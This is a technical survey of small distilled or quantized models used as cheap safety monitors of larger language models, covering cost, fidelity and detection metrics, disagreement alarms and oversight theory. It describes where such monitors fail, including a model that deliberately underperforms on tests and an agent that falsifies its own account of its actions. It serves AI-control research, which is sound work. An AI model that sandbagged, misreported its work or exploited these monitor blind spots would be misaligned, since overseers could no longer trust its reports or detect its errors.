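# Distilled and Quantized Student Models as Cheap Monitors of Larger Models

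## What a student monitor is and what it costs

A student monitor is a small or low-precision language model that checks the work of a larger one. Developers use monitors to catch harmful requests and replies and, when the larger model uses software tools, harmful actions. Safety engineers have long used similar monitors. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys those for systems such as self-driving cars, drones and surgical robots. It describes a component that checks during operation whether a safety property still holds and triggers a corrective action if it doesn't. Engineers keep such components simple to keep them reliable.

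Monitoring every exchange of a large language model with a second model of the same size roughly doubles the compute required, because the second model performs about as many arithmetic operations as the first. Much smaller monitors have also required substantial compute. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first classifiers for screening Claude traffic raised compute costs by 23.7%, and their successors add about 1%. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some launches. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, cites OpenAI's statement that monitoring all tool-using work by its model Astra requires significant compute.

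Developers make monitors cheaper mainly through distillation and quantization, and many small monitors use both. Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Quantization stores a model's weights, the numbers set during training, using fewer bits for each one.

### Three arrangements

A student can serve as a monitor in three ways.

(a) *A student classifier scores the traffic.* The teacher is a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, and it can be unrelated to the monitored model. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) used Llama-Guard-3, a Meta guard model with 8 billion parameters (weights), to train a text classifier with 435 million. The student reads a prompt, alone or with the reply, and outputs a probability of harm. An operator sets the threshold above which that probability raises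 an alarm.

(b) *A copy answers the same input, and disagreement raises an alarm.* Here the teacher is the monitored model itself, and the copy is a distilled or quantized version of it. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested a simple case in which a lower-bit version of a small model monitored the 8-bit version by answering the same multiple-choice questions. This kind of alarm doesn't require a definition of harm, but it is useful only if the two versions disagree mainly where the original is wrong.

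(c) *A copy judges its original's output.* The copy is again made from the monitored model, but the developer gives it the finished output and an instruction to assess it. The copy then applies whatever compression preserved of what the original had learned about harm and error.

The value of high fidelity, a close match between a student's outputs and its teacher's, depends on how the student is used. It helps a student classifier, because the developer chose to trust the teacher's verdicts. But an alarm that triggers when the student and teacher disagree would never trigger if the student were a perfect copy. A perfect copy used as a judge would share every blind spot of the model that wrote the output.

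### Distillation

In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers into smaller, faster models. The original ensembles were too large for uses such as search engines and hearing aids. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton and colleagues (2015) developed the approach further, called it distillation, and added a setting called temperature.

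The procedure starts with a transfer set, a collection of inputs that may or may not carry correct labels. For each input the teacher produces one raw score, or logit, per possible label. A function called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities p that sum to one. The student processes the same input and produces its own probabilities q. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

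L = (1 − α) · CE(y, q) + α · KL(p ‖ q)

The first part, the cross-entropy to the true label y, is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to y. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, the sum over all labels of p · log(p/q), which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The weight on the teacher is α, which is between 0 and 1.

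Suppose a prompt is unsafe, and the teacher gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.7. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is −log 0.7 = 0.36, and the divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.3) = 0.12. At α = 0.5 the loss is 0.24. Raising the student's probability to 0.9 would reduce the divergence to zero. Raising it further would still reduce the cross-entropy but would increase the divergence, so the two objectives can conflict.

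Researchers write this loss differently and weight its two parts differently. Some write the second part as the cross-entropy between p and q, which equals the divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so it leads to the same student. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) attaches α to the true label instead and sets it to zero in its main experiments. This is α = 1 in the formula above, where the student is trained only to imitate the teacher. Lee and colleagues weight the two parts equally. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the teacher.

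Temperature, written τ, divides every logit before the softmax. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 4, a two-label teacher's probability of 0.9 becomes 0.63, and 0.999 becomes 0.85. This softening matters because a confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one label, but much of what the student can learn is in the ratios among the small remaining probabilities, which show what hazard category came second and by how much. Teacher and student use the same raised temperature during training, and the student goes back to τ = 1 afterwards. Raising the temperature also shrinks the teacher's training signal by a factor of τ², so developers multiply the second part of the loss by τ² to keep the balance that α sets.

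A very high temperature makes the student match all of the teacher's logits equally, including those for labels the teacher rates as very unlikely. This can waste a tiny student's capacity. In tests on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that temperatures from 2.5 to 4 worked best for a student with two layers of 30 units. With 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results.

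The same digit tests suggest how much a student can learn from a larger model's probabilities. A large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test, mostly because its bias term for "3", a constant added to the score for that answer, was far too low. Raising that constant cut the total to 109 errors, 14 of them on threes. A student classifier might likewise learn something about a kind of harm missing from its transfer set and still almost never flag it. This is easy to correct by tuning on test examples of the missing class, but the developer of a monitor may not have any.

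The alternative is to train on the teacher's answers alone. Developers do this when an interface returns only text, and sometimes by choice. Training then treats the teacher's top label as certain, so the divergence reduces to ordinary cross-entropy with that label, and a verdict the teacher reached at 0.51 looks the same as one at 0.99. In theory this discards information, but the evidence for safety classifiers is mixed. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, used the teacher's logits to distill Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard into one small enough to run on a phone. They gained 1.3 percentage points on a combined accuracy score, but their comparison was with training that used no teacher. Lee and colleagues varied the temperature and got their best results with answers alone.

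### Quantization

Developers usually store a language model's weights as 16-bit numbers. The plainest way to use fewer bits is round-to-nearest quantization, which replaces each weight by the closest point on an evenly spaced grid. For a group of weights and a budget of b bits, Khan and T compute a step s, an integer code k for each weight w, and the restored weight ŵ:

s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

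k = round((w − min) / s)

ŵ = k · s + min

For example, a group's weights might run from −0.30 to 0.45 and be stored in 4 bits. Four bits allow 16 codes and therefore 15 steps, so s = 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. A weight of 0.12 lies (0.12 + 0.30) / 0.05 = 8.4 steps above the minimum, so its code is 8 and the restored weight is 8 · 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.10. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) notes that the rounding error never exceeds half a step, which is 0.025 here. With 8 bits, the step would be about 0.003 and the same weight would be restored as 0.1206.

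The step size depends on the largest and smallest weights in the group, so one outlier makes the rounding coarser for every weight in it. If the largest weight were 1.95 instead of 0.45, the step would triple to 0.15 and the weight of 0.12 would be rounded to 0.15. Small groups limit how many weights an outlier affects, but each group has to store its own scale and offset. Khan and T count 32 extra bits per group, so a 4-bit format with groups of 128 uses 4.25 bits per weight.

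Rounding changes every weight slightly, and these changes carry through the layers to the final logits. The copy usually still gives the original's answer if that answer scored well above the others, but it can give a different one if the top two were nearly tied. This change of answer is called a flip.

Some developers continue to train the model with the rounding in place, as Fedorov and colleagues did, so that the weights can adapt to the grid. This usually preserves accuracy better at low bit counts than rounding alone, but the result is a newly trained model rather than the original plus rounding noise. That difference matters little for a student classifier but more for a copy meant to stand in for the monitored model.

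### The cost of one monitor

Two rules of thumb estimate the arithmetic and memory needed to run a monitor. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives this rule, with an added term for the length of the text. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight.

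The table applies both rules to three sizes of guard model. Its last column compares each guard with a hypothetical 100-billion-parameter monitored model, assuming both process the same number of tokens.

| Guard's parameters | Operations per token | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Share of the monitored model's operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 8% |
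| 1 billion | 2 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | 1% |
| 0.4 billion | 0.8 billion | 0.8 GB | 0.2 GB | 0.4% |

Real models come close to the memory figures. Fedorov and colleagues list 14.9 GB for Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard and 2.8 GB for its nominal 1-billion-parameter one, which takes up the space of 1.5 billion parameters because the phone software stores one large table twice. Their compressed student takes 0.4 GB. Most of the reduction came from storing the weights in 4 bits, and a smaller part from removing whole layers and neurons. Removing unused tokens from the output layer saved a final 0.13 GB by shrinking it from 263 million parameters to 41,000. This was possible because a guard needs only about 20 tokens, for "safe", "unsafe", the category numbers and some punctuation, while a general language model must be able to output any of some 128,000.

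The arithmetic rule somewhat overstates how much compute small models save. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds corrections for text length and vocabulary, and both grow in relative weight as a model shrinks. Under its formula, going from 8 billion parameters to 1 billion doubles the relative weight of the first correction and quadruples that of the second. A small monitor that reads very long transcripts therefore saves less compute than its size suggests. If the monitored model is sparse, each token passes through only some of its parameters, and only those count towards operations. A monitor's compute is therefore a larger fraction of such a model's than of a dense model's of the same total size.

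The number of operations a model performs does not by itself determine how long it takes to run or how much it costs. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models the delay per token as a fixed overhead plus either the time needed to read the weights and other data from memory or the time needed to do the arithmetic, whichever is larger. Which is larger depends on whether the model is processing a prompt or generating an answer. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that a model processes a whole prompt in one parallel pass but generates its answer one token at a time, running the full model once for each token.

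On a chip that moves 2 terabytes and performs 300 trillion operations per second, fetching the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes 8 milliseconds. With a single user, reading 1,000 tokens takes 16 trillion operations, or 53 milliseconds, so arithmetic limits the reading speed. Writing 1,000 tokens requires fetching the weights 1,000 times, which takes 8 seconds. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits cuts the writing time to about 2 seconds but doesn't change the reading time, unless the chip can also do the arithmetic at lower precision. Serving many users at once narrows the gap between reading and writing times, because the users share each fetch of the weights.

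A student classifier that reads a finished exchange and emits one label runs efficiently, as does a copy that returns only a verdict on its original's output. A monitor that writes out its reasoning first loses much of that advantage. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that its reasoning classifier can take a lot of time and compute. A disagreement alarm on open-ended text is also demanding to run, because the copy has to write its own answer. Khan and T avoided this by using multiple-choice questions, which need only one reading pass, but their 6-bit copy still had to fetch 0.76 times as many bytes as the 8-bit model it was checking. Quantization alone makes a copy smaller without reducing its operations. A 4-bit copy of the 100-billion-parameter model would need 50 GB instead of 200 GB but would still perform 200 billion operations per token.

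Lee and colleagues measured the cost of processing one test set on a rented chip at 8.3 cents with the 8-billion-parameter teacher and 2.2 cents with the 435-million-parameter student. The student had 5% of the teacher's parameters but cost 26% as much, with 25% of the delay per token and 12% of the peak memory. They also estimated that the student used 0.6% as many operations as the teacher, but their count for the teacher is nearly eight times the figure given by the rule of two operations per parameter, so the dollar cost is the better guide.

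Instead of a student, developers can use a probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations. A probe adds almost no compute because the model produces those activations anyway. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the monitored model's size. Developers can also chain monitors into a cascade, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), where a probe's output determines which exchanges a more compute-intensive classifier examines.

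### Measures of fidelity and detection

Two measures describe how closely a student follows its teacher. *Top-1 agreement* is the share of inputs on which both give the same top label. If they match on 970 of 1,000 prompts, agreement is 97% and the other 30 prompts are called flips. *Average KL* is the KL divergence used in the distillation loss, averaged over the test inputs, and it also reflects differences in confidence. For example, if the teacher gives the top label a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.7, they count as agreeing, but the KL divergence is 0.12.

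Two models can agree simply because both are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that a student has copied its teacher. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. As a control, they train another student on an independent teacher and check whether the original student matches its teacher more closely than the control student matches that same teacher.

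The remaining measures concern detection.

- *Recall* is the share of truly bad cases that the monitor flags. Catching 90 of 100 harmful prompts is a recall of 90%.
- *False alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Flagging 10 of 1,000 ordinary prompts is a rate of 1%.
- *Base rate* is the share of all traffic that is truly bad. One harmful prompt in every 1,000 is a base rate of 0.1%.
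- *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1, the bad case wins three of the four pairings, for an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5.

Whether an output is bad has to be judged independently of the student and its teacher. Ferreira and colleagues argue that researchers should score a monitor on the wrong outputs it detects rather than the unusual inputs it detects, since unusual inputs are often harmless and familiar ones are sometimes dangerous. The same caution applies to flips, which show that two models differ but not which one is wrong.

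A monitor's *precision*, the share of its alarms that are genuine, depends on the base rate of harmful prompts. If a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate screens a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, it flags 900 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision is about 8%. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless prompts, its precision would be 99%. Many studies of guard models report *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which for this monitor is 0.94 on the even test set and 0.15 on the million prompts. *AUPRC*, the area under the curve of precision against recall, also depends on the base rate. AUROC doesn't, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones with far more false alarms than an operator could accept. For that reason, Khan and T also report a version of AUROC limited to false alarm rates of at most 20%, and *Constitutional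 Classifiers++* compares its detectors at thresholds where each refuses 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations.

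## What agreement with the teacher can and cannot guarantee

Developers like to measure agreement because it needs no human labels. They run the student and the teacher on the same traffic and count how often their outputs differ. This count can put an upper bound on a student classifier's error rate, but it gives little information about rare harms. High agreement is a weakness if the monitor works by raising an alarm when the student and teacher disagree.

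### The error bound for a student classifier

Suppose a student classifier labels a prompt wrongly. Either the teacher gave the same wrong label or the two labels differ, so every student error is also a teacher error or a flip. Over any set of prompts, this gives:

student's error rate ≤ teacher's error rate + disagreement rate

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) proves a version of this bound for disagreement measured on a sample. The paper uses it to certify a large network through a simpler one whose error can already be limited, but the inequality also works in the other direction. A developer who knows the teacher's error rate can put an upper limit on the student's by measuring how often the two disagree on unlabelled inputs. Those inputs must come from the same distribution as the traffic in question, and the bound needs a margin for sampling error.

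The argument applies to each prompt separately, so it also holds on any subset of prompts. On harmful prompts, every error is a miss, so the student's recall is at least the teacher's recall minus their disagreement rate on those prompts. If the teacher catches 95% of harmful prompts and the student disagrees with it on 4% of them, the student catches at least 91%. On harmless prompts, the student's false alarm rate is at most the teacher's plus their disagreement rate there.

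Flips, where the student's label differs from the teacher's, can also improve accuracy. Stanton and colleagues point out that a student can outperform its teacher only if it fails to match it. With only two labels, a flip corrects an error if the teacher was wrong and creates one if the teacher was right. If a teacher mislabels 50 of 1,000 prompts and the student flips 30 of the 1,000 labels, the student could make anywhere from 20 to 80 errors.

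### Why average agreement fails on rare harms

Let ε be the disagreement rate over all traffic and π the base rate of harmful requests. Flips on harmful prompts can't outnumber all flips, so:

π · (disagreement on harmful prompts) ≤ ε

disagreement on harmful prompts ≤ ε / π

If 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a student that agrees with its teacher 99% of the time could still disagree on every harmful one, because a 1% disagreement rate allows 10,000 disagreements. Agreement of 99% therefore guarantees nothing about recall. Guaranteeing at most 5% disagreement on the harmful requests would require 99.995% overall agreement, or at most 50 disagreements in the million. Confirming that level of agreement with 95% confidence would take a random sample of about 60,000 requests with no disagreements.

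Even a useless student can reach high agreement when harmful requests are rare. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a teacher with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate flags 10,890 of them in total, including false alarms. A student that labels every request safe disagrees with the teacher only on those 10,890, so its agreement is 98.9% even though its recall is zero. If the teacher's false alarm rate were 0.1%, the same student's agreement would be 99.8%.

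Agreement with the teacher on ordinary requests does not guarantee agreement on harmful ones, because the two follow different distributions. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) defines disagreement discrepancy as two classifiers' disagreement on one distribution minus their disagreement on another. A student that disagrees with its teacher on 1% of ordinary requests and 30% of harmful ones has a discrepancy of 29 percentage points, but this barely affects the average disagreement over all traffic when harmful requests are rare.

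Measuring disagreement on known harmful prompts solves this problem but requires labels again. A developer without labels can still get a better guarantee by counting flips only among the requests that the teacher flags. If the student drops 5% of the 10,890 flagged requests, it drops about 545. At worst, all of those are among the 900 harmful requests that the teacher caught, which leaves 355 and a guaranteed recall of about 36%. With the more precise teacher, which flags 1,899 requests, the same 5% drop rate leaves a guaranteed recall of about 80%. Formal verification aims for a stronger guarantee, a proven limit on flips for every input in a defined region.

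### Recall and false alarms of a disagreement alarm

When the monitored model is wrong, a disagreement alarm fails only if the copy gives the same wrong answer. When the monitored model is right, any different answer from the copy is a false alarm. This gives two formulas:

recall = 1 − agreement when the monitored model is wrong

false alarm rate = 1 − agreement when the monitored model is right

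*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) measures these two kinds of agreement separately. Where distillation had a clear effect in its experiments, it usually raised agreement most on the teacher's errors, but a student used as an alarm needs to disagree with the teacher on those errors.

The table applies the formulas to 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong, and to three hypothetical copies.

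| Copy | Agreement when the model is wrong | Agreement when the model is right | Overall agreement | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less faithful | 0.60 | 0.95 | 93.25% | 200 | 475 | 30% |
| More faithful | 0.80 | 0.97 | 96.15% | 100 | 285 | 26% |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0 | 0 | no alarms |

The more faithful copy raises fewer false alarms but catches half as many errors, and a smaller share of its alarms are genuine.

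Overall agreement also caps recall. Each flip can catch at most one error, so the alarm's recall is at most the disagreement rate divided by the monitored model's error rate. A copy that agrees on 99% of these answers produces 100 flips, which would catch only 20% of the 500 errors even if every flip fell on an error.

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that two independently trained networks with the same architecture disagree on new inputs about as often as each one errs. Suppose each errs on 500 of 10,000 questions with two possible answers, and they disagree on 500. Exactly one network is wrong in each disagreement, and their error totals are equal, so each is wrong in 250 of the disagreements. An alarm that fires when they disagree would catch half of the first network's errors and raise 250 false alarms, which is better precision than either imperfect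 copy in the table achieves.

That comparison is valid only when the relation holds. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that the theory behind the relation depends on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Calibration can worsen as disagreement grows, and checking it on new data requires labels.

With more than two possible answers, the rate of agreement on errors is the rate at which the copy is also wrong multiplied by the rate at which it then gives the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the second rate at about 60% on average for pairs of language models on one set of multiple-choice questions, and at 97% for a closely related pair. If a second model also fails on 80% of the monitored model's errors, an alarm triggered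 by disagreement catches 52% of those errors when the second rate is 60%, and 22% when it is 97%.

### What counts as a disagreement

Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, but two correct free-text answers rarely use the same words. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) considers a rule that blocks an answer whenever two runs of the same system differ. The rule's false alarm rate equals the chance that two harmless runs differ, which is close to 100% for a model that samples its wording. A disagreement alarm on open-ended text has the same problem, so it needs a rule about which differences matter.

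Xu also gives a formula for that choice. Suppose an answer contains m details, each of which varies harmlessly between runs with probability q, independently of the others. An alarm that compares all of them has a false alarm rate of:

1 − (1 − q)^m

With 20 details and q = 5%, that is 64%. Comparing fewer details lowers the rate but misses any fault in the rest.

Xu tested this on a simulated service that sometimes gave one customer another customer's data. Language models compared pairs of runs, either on the requested item alone or on the whole answer. Comparing only the requested item caught 99.7% of leaks in that item but 1.4% of leaks mentioned in passing, and it flagged 0.9% of clean traffic. Comparing whole answers caught 90.4% of the leaks mentioned in passing but flagged 75.7% of clean traffic. The runs all came from one system, and a distilled or quantized copy would add its own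 differences in wording and content.

### Fidelity against independence

A student that judges traffic in place of a trusted teacher must agree with that teacher, above all on harmful inputs. A student used to raise an alarm when it disagrees with the monitored model must disagree exactly where that model errs and agree everywhere else. One student can't fully serve both purposes, and its overall agreement rate doesn't show which one it suits.

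When the distillation loss measures only divergence from the teacher, it is lowest for a perfect copy, which would never disagree with the teacher and so could never flag its errors. Adding the true labels pulls the student away from the teacher on training inputs where the teacher is wrong. But a teacher may make few errors on data it has already learned. One of Mason-Williams and colleagues' image classifiers was right on 99.98% of its training images but only about 61% of test images. A developer who reused that training set would give the student almost no teacher errors to learn from. New labelled data would help, but it would also make the student less a copy of the teacher and more an independent model.

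Quantization also changes a model's answers without regard to whether they were right. Rounding mostly changes an answer when the original's top options were nearly tied, so a quantized copy should be better at exposing low-confidence errors than confident ones. But near ties can already be found from the original's own probabilities, without running a second model. A quantized copy is therefore worth running only if its disagreements pick out errors that those probabilities don't.

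Deliberate underperformance might be an exception. Tice and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Mahran (2026) discusses in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, added random noise to the weights of models that had been instructed to do badly on tests. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before the underlying ability. If rounding did the same, a quantized copy would differ from its original exactly where the original was deliberately underperforming. But rounding changes the weights differently from random noise, and by an amount that depends on the number format, so these results don't establish that quantized copies can reveal underperformance.

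### A partition theory of oversight

Mahran's paper, from October 2026, asks when a second monitor can add anything at all. The theory describes each monitor by which situations it can tell apart. It has four parts:

- *Perception.* A map P assigns each possible input s an internal state P(s). If P(s) = P(s′), the monitor can't distinguish s from s′.
- *Partition.* These indistinguishable inputs form groups called cells. A partition is the full set of cells, and one partition refines another if each of its cells lies inside a single cell of the other.
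- *Behaviour.* The theory assumes that a monitor's output depends on the input only through P(s). Two inputs in one cell therefore always get the same verdict. The theory excludes memory between inputs and treats the random seed of a sampling model as part of the input.
- *Join.* Several monitors together separate two inputs if at least one of them does. The join is the partition that results from overlaying all of theirs.

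An added monitor therefore lets the group distinguish more pairs of inputs if and only if it separates a pair that no existing monitor separates.

Mahran illustrates the theory with worked solutions to a problem. Each has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible inputs. A judge that reads only the final answer divides these inputs into ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. A second judge that also reads only the final answer adds nothing, however capable it is. A judge that reads only the reasoning divides the inputs into just two cells, but together with the first judge it separates all twenty.

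A monitor must separate inputs to judge them correctly, but it may give two inputs different internal states and still label both wrongly. The partitions are also exact, whereas a real model may distinguish two inputs weakly or only some of the time. Mahran does not establish how well the results carry over to such cases.

### A copy that reads the same text

Whether a copy meets the criterion depends on what counts as separating two inputs. Mahran allows the boundary of a system to be drawn in more than one place, and notes that a system able to repeat its prompt word for word already separates every prompt from every other. If that counts as separation, no monitor reading the same prompt can refine the system's partition, whether the monitor is a copy, an unrelated model or a human expert. All such monitors then fail the criterion, so it provides no reason to prefer an independent one to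 a copy.

One could instead count only the final answers, so that two prompts share a cell whenever a model gives them the same answer. The copy would then add a distinction if it gave different answers to any two prompts that the original answers the same way. Nearly every imperfect copy would do this, even one that flips answers at random. Both imperfect copies in the table would, although one catches twice as many errors as the other.

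The partition theory describes which inputs a group of monitors could distinguish, while an alarm's usefulness depends on how often the copy differs from the teacher on errors and how often on correct answers. A copy that distinguishes no new inputs can still catch a mistake by using the same text better. The theory doesn't count that benefit, or any gain from averaging the votes of repeated samples from one judge. Only a perfect copy adds nothing in both senses, and the recall formula already showed that it adds nothing.

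Xu's bound gives a graded limit for monitors that read the same text. Let P₀ be the distribution of transcripts from clean runs and P₁ the distribution from runs with a violation. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of transcripts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean cases that a monitor approves. If A is the set of transcripts a monitor approves, then:

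balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ · [P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½ · TV

When the total variation distance is 0.5, no monitor can exceed 75% accuracy. This limit also applies to a model and its copy working on the same transcript, because together they form a single monitor of that transcript.

Xu divides a monitor's shortfall from 100% into three parts. The irreducible part comes from transcripts that look the same in clean and bad runs. The knowledge part comes from differences the monitor can't recognise because it lacks some fact. The rest, which Xu calls utilisation, comes from failing to use the information the monitor has. A copy that reads the same text can't reduce the irreducible part. A copy made only by compressing the original is also unlikely to contain facts the original lacks. If such a copy helps, it is therefore most likely to do so by reducing the utilisation part.

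Monitors can make many errors by using the available information poorly. Xu's simulated leaks included obvious ones, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, for which TV = 1 and a 20-line program scored 100%. On these, nine language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind raised the average of seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%. When the leaked value looked exactly like a legitimate one, so that TV = 0, the same sentence left them at chance. These models are well behind the current frontier and the leaks were artificial, but the experiment separates errors caused by missing information from errors caused by using it poorly. A monitor that reads the same text might correct the second kind, though a faithful copy of the original model is likely to repeat its omissions.

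Where the information is missing, a monitor needs a different input. In Xu's tests, models told to imagine a second run with the other customer's data changed were still 50.4% accurate. Giving them an actual second run and a rule for comparing the two raised accuracy to 90.0%. The same method was less dependable for detecting sycophancy (answers that follow the user's stated opinion), with accuracy ranging from 50% to 100% depending on the model.

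Mahran reaches a related conclusion about text that the monitored model controls. If an overseer checks several sources against one another, a model that can falsify one of them can hide only distinctions that all the others miss. If a copy judges an agent solely from the agent's own account of its actions, letting the copy also read a tool log that the agent can't alter could expose a false account.

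## Experiments on how closely students copy their teachers

Training a student on a teacher's outputs doesn't guarantee a close match, even when the student is large enough to reproduce the teacher exactly. Researchers have measured this gap mostly in image classifiers and small language models, not monitors, but their results are still relevant to what kind of monitor a distilled student can be.

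### An identical network that didn't match its teacher

Early distillation researchers mostly reported the student's accuracy and paid little attention to whether its answers matched the teacher's. In 2021, Stanton and colleagues measured the two separately. They began with self-distillation, where the student has the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle match it perfectly.

In the easy case, they trained a small digit-recognition network on only 200 images, and it reached 84% to 86% accuracy. They then trained an identical network on that teacher's outputs for 60,000 digit images and up to 697,932 more handwriting images. With enough images, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test digits. The teacher was wrong on at least 14% of those digits, so the student must have repeated over 90% of its errors.

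The harder case was CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The teacher was ResNet-56, a much deeper network, and the student again had the same architecture. Agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the transfer set. With few added images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, and its accuracy fell as agreement rose. When the teacher was an average of three networks and more accurate than the student, agreement and accuracy rose together.

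The researchers then tested possible causes. Lack of capacity couldn't explain the gap in self-distillation, and larger students barely improved agreement with averaged teachers. Another architecture, a larger image collection and a text task (judging whether film reviews are positive) gave similar results. More varied training images helped only a little. With an average of five networks as the teacher, ordinary cropping and mirroring gave 84.5% agreement at a temperature of 4, and the best of the heavier augmentation schemes gave 86%. In many cases, control students trained to imitate a different teacher agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore came from both models being good at the task.

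The main cause of the mismatch between students and teachers was optimization, the process that adjusts the student's weights during training. The students often failed to match their teachers even on the training images. Agreement on the training set was 95% with the 50,000 synthetic images but only 60% under the heaviest image distortions. In a simpler test with a smaller network, ResNet-20, training agreement was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

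Stanton and colleagues next started the ResNet-20 student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the trained student matched the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference to test agreement, which was 77.1% with them and 77.2% without.

Quantization avoids the optimization problem that these students failed to solve, because it starts from the teacher's final weights and changes each one only slightly. A distilled copy that starts from other weights has to learn to match the teacher's behaviour, and may not succeed. Among student classifiers trained on averaged teachers, the one with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, which helps when an operator sets an alarm threshold on the student's probabilities.

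### Which of the teacher's answers a student copies

To find out whether students pick up more of a teacher's knowledge or more of its mistakes, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 4,189 models on images, audio and text. For each teacher they trained ten students at each of three values of α, the weight on the teacher in the distillation loss, and compared them with two controls:

- *Labels alone.* In self-distillation, this network has the teacher's architecture and starting weights but learns from the true labels, with the training data in a different order. It shows how far two models agree without any distillation.
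- *A uniform "teacher".* This network trains with the distillation loss, but the teacher's probabilities are replaced by an equal probability for every label. It shows what softer training targets do when they carry no information.

The researchers count knowledge as transferred only if the student is significantly closer to the teacher than both controls on most of their four measures of similarity. They then split the added agreement in two:

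Δ(right) = student's agreement − control's agreement, where the teacher is right

Δ(wrong) = student's agreement − control's agreement, where the teacher is wrong

The table gives the share of test inputs on which each model's top answer differed from the teacher's. The distilled students used α = 0.9, and the uniform-teacher figures are for whichever α gave the closest match. SpeechCommands contains short spoken words. The text models, Nano-GPT and its half-width version Pico-GPT, predict the next character in a collection of Shakespeare's writing.

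| Teacher and student | Labels alone | Uniform teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to itself, TinyImageNet | 15.3% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| Same, teacher trained on distorted images | 19.6% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| VGGish to itself, SpeechCommands | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Nano-GPT to itself, Shakespeare | 24.6% | 24.2% | 18.2% |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 49.8% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
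| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18, ImageNet | 26.4% | 25.9% | 23.5% |
| Nano-GPT to Pico-GPT, Shakespeare | 25.2% | 25.2% | 21.4% |

In the first row, distillation had almost no effect. That teacher had nearly memorised its training images and typically gave the correct label a probability of about 99.9%, so its outputs were almost the same as the labels. A teacher trained on randomly distorted images fitted its training data less closely and scored better on test images. Its outputs carried more information beyond the labels, and distillation cut the student's disagreement with it by 6 percentage points.

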